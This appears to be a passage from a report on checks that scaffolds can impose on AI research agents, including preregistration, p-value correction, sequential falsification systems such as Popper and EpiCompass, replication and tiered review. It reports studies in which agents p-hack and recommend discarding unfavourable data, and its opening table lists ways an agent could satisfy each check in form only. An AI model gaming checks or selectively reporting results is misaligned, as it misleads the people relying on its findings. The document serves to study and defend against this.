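A company could build checks into the scaffold so that the agent has to test a claim before reporting it. An evaluator who audits a trace finds an untested claim only after the agent has made it. Scientists have long used such checks on their own work. The table lists eight, in the order they come up in a project.

| Check | Error it prevents | How an agent could comply in form only |
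| --- | --- | --- |
| State the hypothesis and a result that would refute it | Reinterpreting the claim to fit whatever happens | Name a refuting result that could hardly occur |
| Register the analysis before seeing the data | Picking the analysis that gives the best result | Try many analyses first, then register the winner |
| Name rival explanations | Crediting the claim with evidence that a rival also predicts | List only rivals that nobody believes |
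| Run a severe test | Treating an easy pass as strong evidence | Call a routine check severe |
| Keep every run | Hiding failures | Do the trial runs where the log doesn't reach |
| Update a recorded belief | Ignoring a result or overreacting to it | Start with a belief so high that no likely result would change the verdict |
| Hold out data | Mistaking a good fit to old data for a prediction | Test on the held-out data repeatedly until something works |
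| Have another party replicate the result | Errors peculiar to one agent, program or instrument | Let a copy of the same model rerun the same code |

Software can enforce some of these checks by timestamping the plan, saving every run and locking the held-out file. But a person, or at least an independent model, has to judge whether a rival explanation is serious or a test is severe. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that agents now routinely calculate statistical significance, but few check whether the test was appropriate, used enough data or allowed for the number of tests tried.

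### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%, so a single analysis of data with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a false positive. With 20 independent analyses, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Trying many analyses and reporting only the significant results is called *p-hacking*. Analyses of the same dataset usually overlap, so the chance for 20 of them is lower than 64%, but an agent can easily try hundreds.

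*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) measured how often agents do this. The researchers simulated an employment programme that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured at two dates. They let the agents choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the analysis, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result for 54% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol for 88% and GPT-6-Luna for 98%. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on new data with no effect, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant. The programs were therefore sound, and the false positives came from choosing among them after seeing the results.

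Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses, but this did not solve the problem because the list of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data.

Agents p-hack in ordinary business use too. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare two versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent recommended removing data from unfavourable days.

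Other studies found less selective reporting. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two agents to pick whichever defensible analysis best matched a given hypothesis. The share of significant negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and both changes could easily be due to chance. One agent shifted only in its final verdict. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a review of the agent's code and model calls found no significant misrepresentation, although 7 of 11 people had expected it to p-hack or cherry-pick. The task probably explains some of the difference, because an agent that has to answer a fixed question has fewer results to choose from than one that may report anything it finds.

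Readers can't rely on the final report to reveal p-hacking. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas often drew opposite conclusions from the same data. Even so, 86% of the reports passed an AI check of their methods, and a majority of human experts approved 78%.

### Registering the plan

*Preregistration* means publicly recording the hypothesis, methods and analysis before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies of how AI agents behave. In it, researchers record the exact model, prompts, settings and rules for excluding responses, along with how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

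That history matters because small choices can reverse a result. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned earlier. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

Registration doesn't help if the agent has already analysed the data. A scaffold can prevent this by giving the agent only a description of the columns, storing its plan, and then releasing the data.

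This doesn't work when a language model is itself the measuring instrument, for example when it reads food diaries and judges on which of two days a person ate less. The model is always available, so a researcher can try prompts until one gives the desired answer and then register that prompt. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, proposed a solution in June:

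1. Settle the prompts and the analysis using current models.
2. Register them, along with a rule for which future models qualify.
3. Wait for the first qualifying model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

They tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. They counted a combination as a successful hack if its result was at least three percentage points above the truth. On the next model released, 17 of 23 hacks failed on one task and 32 of 44 failed on the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, in which 6 of 7 hacks failed on the new model. The average wait for a new model would have been 14.5 days.

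The diary figures are weak evidence, because a three-point threshold is very low for 100 diaries. A model that guessed at random would reach it about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such "hacks" would disappear on the next model, close to the 73% observed. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the rate that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. The method also can't remove a bias that the old and new models share. It does prevent researchers from tuning a prompt to the new model, because that model doesn't exist yet when they write the prompt.

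### Correcting an unregistered result

If nobody registered a plan, an evaluator can sometimes correct the p-value afterwards, because she can rerun an agent from the same starting point. Gunsilius and colleagues draw many small random samples from the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They separate the samples where the p-value is at least as low as the original from those where it is higher. Then they rerun the agent on samples from both groups and count how often it picks the same analysis again. If those shares are a₁ for the favourable samples and a₀ for the others, then

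corrected p = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀)

An agent that ignores the results will pick the analysis equally often on favourable samples and on the others, so the p-value stays the same. GPT-6-Luna picked the same analysis again on 10.1% of the favourable samples and 0.31% of the others. At those rates, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.50.

The correction reduced false positives from 98% to 5.1%, but it took 640 reruns per dataset and made real effects harder to find. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test named in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test, with 240 reruns, detected an effect 49% of the time. Registering a test in advance therefore takes less computation and detects real effects more often, if the researcher knows which outcome to name.

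### How much a passed test is worth

Registration prevents the agent from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards, but almost any claim might still pass the registered test. Suppose an evaluator thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and it passes a test that 95% of true claims and 90% of false claims pass. The probability that the claim is true rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. If only 10% of false claims passed, it would rise to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or 90%.

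The table extends this to several independent tests, and to a claim that starts with a 10% chance of being true. An agent's guess may well start that low if the agent produces hundreds of hypotheses.

| Tests passed | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One that 90% of false claims pass | 51% | 10% |
| Ten that 90% of false claims pass | 63% | 16% |
| One that 10% of false claims pass | 90% | 51% |
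| Two that 10% of false claims pass | 99% | 91% |

An agent can easily fill a report with weak tests. The hypothesis that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit "passed" 21 of them, one for each recorded crossing of the Sun by Mercury, but any other explanation for the extra 38 arcseconds per century in the orbit's precession would have passed too.

The share of false claims that pass a test is often a guess. An evaluator can sometimes measure it by running the test on claims she knows are false, such as claims about data she has shuffled.

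### Popper

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system that designs its own tests and limits how often the whole series gives a false positive. They named it after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. It works in five steps:

1. An agent reads the hypothesis and a description of the available data, but not the data themselves. It works out something that should be true if the hypothesis is false. For example, if a gene has nothing to do with a disease, it should be equally active in cells that the disease affects and cells that it doesn't.
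2. A language model scores how strongly this prediction follows, and the system discards weak ones.
3. Another agent writes and runs code to test the prediction and reports a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.
5. If the product reaches 10, the system accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed limit.

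The e-values work like a series of fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. So if each test is valid, the system will accept at most 10% of false hypotheses, even if it stops as soon as the evidence looks good.

The formula e = κp^(κ−1) converts a p-value (p) into an e-value (e), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. One published example, which is consistent with κ = ½, tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal.

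| Round | Test | p-value | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins involved with interleukin-2? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do genetic variants that affect ZAP70 also affect interleukin-2 activity? | No result | |
| 4 | Do rare variants in ZAP70 go with immune traits linked to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

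The final product is half of what the three p-values give, so the system apparently counted the missing result as a p-value of 1, which is a sensible penalty for a failed attempt.

To measure false positives, the team shuffled the columns of real datasets so that no hypothesis about them was true. Popper accepted 8% to 10% of these false hypotheses on three sets of tasks, close to the 10% target. It detected 58% to 64% of true hypotheses. Without the relevance check in step 2, it accepted up to 34% of false ones. Nine computational biologists did about as well as Popper on one set but took almost ten times as long.

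The guarantee depends on the model designing valid tests. With Claude Haiku 3.5 in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system accepted 78% of false hypotheses on one set. Even the second test in the ZAP70 example may break the rule in step 1. ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both active in T cells, a type of immune cell, so their levels could rise and fall together across tissues even if neither affected the other. The shuffled data couldn't reveal this mistake, because shuffling also removes correlations due to a shared cause. Popper's error rate is therefore good evidence that it rarely accepts a hypothesis because of noise, but not that it rarely mistakes correlation for causation.

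### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

Popper tests one hypothesis at a time and doesn't record how strongly the agent believes it. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* introduced in July 2026, keeps a permanent record of many:

1. The agent records a hypothesis, something it predicts, and a starting probability with reasons.
2. It runs a test and attaches the result as evidence for or against the hypothesis.
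3. It certifies that the method was adequate and the result valid. If it doesn't, the software saves the result but doesn't let the probability change.
4. It states a new probability with reasons.
5. It can declare the hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below. It can also shelve a hypothesis it can't test further.
6. It can refine a hypothesis or merge several into a new one, but only after attaching evidence or reaching a verdict.

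The software adds every change to a log that nobody can overwrite. In one task, the agent proposed an explanation based on electronic structure at 0.50 and refuted it at 0.14, then proposed a refined version at 0.58 and refuted that at 0.18. An auditor can read this history in the log instead of inferring it from thousands of lines of text.

The developers gave the agent three materials-science tasks. In each, it had to work out which crystal structures a particular simulation model favors for a family of compounds, and why. They compared it with an agent that planned its work without the protocol, with three runs per condition. In the planning agent's runs, 83% of the research steps were tests and none were belief updates. Part of the difference between the agents comes from the setup, since only the agent using the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs.

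The results don't show that the protocol leads to better conclusions, because nobody knew the right explanations in advance. The agent did sensibly check its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it hadn't yet examined. But it also decided whether its own evidence was valid and how much each result should change its beliefs.

Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, so a typical one was above the threshold for support before it had itself been tested. The agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough, as the developers acknowledge. An evaluator could check which by planting plausible but false hypotheses at 0.8 and counting how many the agent refutes.

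### EpiCompass

EpiCompass, which Yu and colleagues published in November 2026, concentrates on rival hypotheses, and its developers tested it on problems with known answers.

1. After each experiment, it checks every recorded hypothesis against all the results so far and labels each result as support, conflict or neutral.
2. The model divides 100% of its belief among the recorded hypotheses.
3. The agent receives a summary of the leading hypotheses, the results that conflict with them and the questions still open.
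4. When the agent wants a new hypothesis, the model proposes four and picks one, considering both how well it fits the evidence and whether it opens a new direction.
5. Before the agent submits an answer, it sees the full record and may revise the answer or run more experiments.

A weakness of step 2 is that the beliefs always add up to 100%, so belief in one hypothesis can rise simply because belief in the others fell, even if all of them are wrong.

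The table shows success rates on three hidden-law benchmarks. ReAct is the basic loop of reasoning and acting, and Hypothesis Search only adds a choice among four candidates. The version of Popper here tries to refute the agent's answer before the agent submits it, and reports whether the answer passed each test.

| Benchmark | Model | ReAct | Hypothesis Search | Popper | EpiCompass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
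| NewtonBench | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 49.9% | 53.7% | 60.9% |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 40.3% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 67.0% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| Enzyme reactions | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.2% | 61.7% | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.7% | 80.2% | 70.4% | 90.1% |
| | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 69.1% | 70.4% | 67.9% | 85.2% |
| DiscoverPhysics, single attempt | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
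| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.1% | 6.1% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |

EpiCompass had the best or joint best success rate in every row, but some of its leads were tiny. The DiscoverPhysics percentages are consistent with 33 attempts per method, so 3% is probably one success. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, EpiCompass's written explanations on DiscoverPhysics scored lower than ReAct's (0.506 against 0.539).

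Yu and colleagues then removed parts of EpiCompass one after another, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Version | NewtonBench | Enzyme reactions | Prediction error on DiscoverPhysics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 60.9% | 79.0% | 1.42 |
| Without belief updates | 57.7% | 67.9% | 1.39 |
| Also without the final check | 54.6% | 64.2% | 4.32 |
| Also without choosing among candidates | 47.8% | 64.2% | 25.46 |

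Belief updates mattered most for the enzymes, and choosing among candidates mattered most for the physics problems. Because the team removed the parts in only one order, the table doesn't show what each would add alone.

On NewtonBench, the share of runs in which the agent noticed conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. The share in which it considered too few hypotheses fell only slightly, from 16.9% to 14.8%. Evidently, recording open questions doesn't guarantee that the model will think of good answers to them.

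### Whether the scaffold matters

Ríos-García and colleagues compared two scaffolds, both basic loops, and attributed only 1.5% of the explained variation in success to the scaffold. They concluded that changing scaffolds can't by itself repair poor scientific reasoning, which seems to contradict the gains above. But the share that scaffolds explain depends on how different they are. On NewtonBench, replacing a basic loop with EpiCompass raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's success rate by 15 percentage points.

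The choice of model still mattered more than the scaffold, which can make a capable model more careful but can't make up for a weak one. Muse-Glimmer-30B solved 66.5% of the NewtonBench tasks with the basic loop, more than either Gemini model with EpiCompass. Results with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol also depended on the model. On one task, GPT-5.5 recorded an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and settled all of them, while GPT-4.1 recorded 4.0. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses.

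### Held-out data and replication

The simplest protection against a result that fits only the data it came from is to test it on other data, as the re-tests of GPT-6-Luna's programs showed. The agent should get only one attempt at this test. If it can revise its analysis after each failure, 20 attempts on the same held-out data could bring back the 64% chance of a false positive. Holding out data also leaves less for the original analysis, which makes small effects harder to find.

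New data won't expose a fault in the instrument or in the agent's code, so someone else should repeat the work. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large.

The party that repeats a study should receive the registered plan but not the original code or result, and should collect its own data if possible. It should get the full log afterwards. A second agent built on the same model is a poor choice for this role because it is likely to share the first one's mistakes. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes a study in which Luo and colleagues examined two AI research systems and found problems such as choosing favourable benchmarks and selecting results after the fact. These problems were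 easy to overlook in the finished papers and came to light only in the logs and code.

### The cost of checking

Agents can propose hypotheses far faster than laboratories can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental validation as expensive and time-consuming.

Mo therefore recommends checking in tiers, with automatic checks for everything, human review of a sample and of anything suspicious, and a full review for high-stakes claims. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 hypotheses, 50 of them true, and a laboratory has a severe test that takes one week per hypothesis and passes 95% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. Testing them all would take 1,000 weeks, and about 48 true hypotheses and 95 false ones would pass. A quick computer check that passes 95%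 of true hypotheses and 30% of false ones would first reduce the list to about 330. If the two tests make independent errors, about 45 true hypotheses and 29 false ones would pass both. The laboratory would save two thirds of its time and report far fewer false hypotheses, but it would miss about two more true ones.

Strict rules can also discourage useful exploration. Penicillin was discovered by accident, so no registered plan would have included it. In the EpiCompass comparison, adding Popper's tests lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's success on enzyme reactions from 88% to 70%, possibly because the tests used up experiments that the agent needed to explore.

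Mo proposes letting agents explore freely and applying strict checks when they assert a claim. This seems right, but the scaffold should also log the exploration, because a reader needs to know how many ideas the agent tried before it reached a finding.

### One claim taken through the checks

The water company's agent claimed that grease B protects bearings by keeping water out. The invented results below show what it might report at each stage.

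| Stage | What the agent reports |
| --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | Grease B protects bearings by keeping water out. This is false if grease B doesn't reduce damage under water spray, or if it helps just as much in dry conditions. |
| Registered plan | A test rig will run 80 new bearings for three months, 20 for each combination of grease A or B and spray or dry air. An inspector who doesn't know which grease is which will count the damaged ones. The claim passes if grease B has at least six fewer damaged bearings than grease A under spray, and a smaller advantage in dry air. The agent has already tried 14 analyses of the maintenance records. |
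| Rivals | Grease B may be in newer pumps, so every bearing in the test is new. It may simply be a better lubricant, in which case it should also help in dry air. |
| Severe test | Engineers estimated beforehand that the claim would pass 70% of the time if true and 10% if false. Under spray, 14 of 20 bearings with grease A and 5 of 20 with grease B were damaged. In dry air, 3 of 20 were damaged with each grease. The claim passes. |
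| All runs | The log covers all 80 bearings and two earlier attempts that the agent abandoned because the rig leaked. |
| Belief | The probability rises from 40% to 82%. |
| Held-out data | In a neighbouring company's records, which the agent had never seen, pumps on grease B failed 12% less often. The 95% interval runs from 35% less often to 19% more often. The engineers consider this about equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so the probability stays at 82%. |
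| Replication | A university laboratory followed the plan with its own rig. Under spray, 9 of 20 bearings with grease A and 8 of 20 with grease B were damaged. The claim fails, and the probability falls to 61%. |

The belief updates follow from the engineers' estimates. Multiplying odds of 40 to 60 by 0.7 / 0.1 gives a probability of 82%. A true claim fails to replicate 30% of the time and a false one 90%, so the failed replication divides the odds by three and lowers the probability to 61%.

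The agent should now report that the claim is somewhat more likely true than false and that the two rig tests disagree. The university's test damaged fewer bearings with grease A, so its spray may have been too gentle to show a difference. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the result, so the company should register a third test in which both laboratories measure how much water reaches the bearings. Under the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol's thresholds, the agent could have declared the claim supported after the first rig test, when its probability reached 82%.
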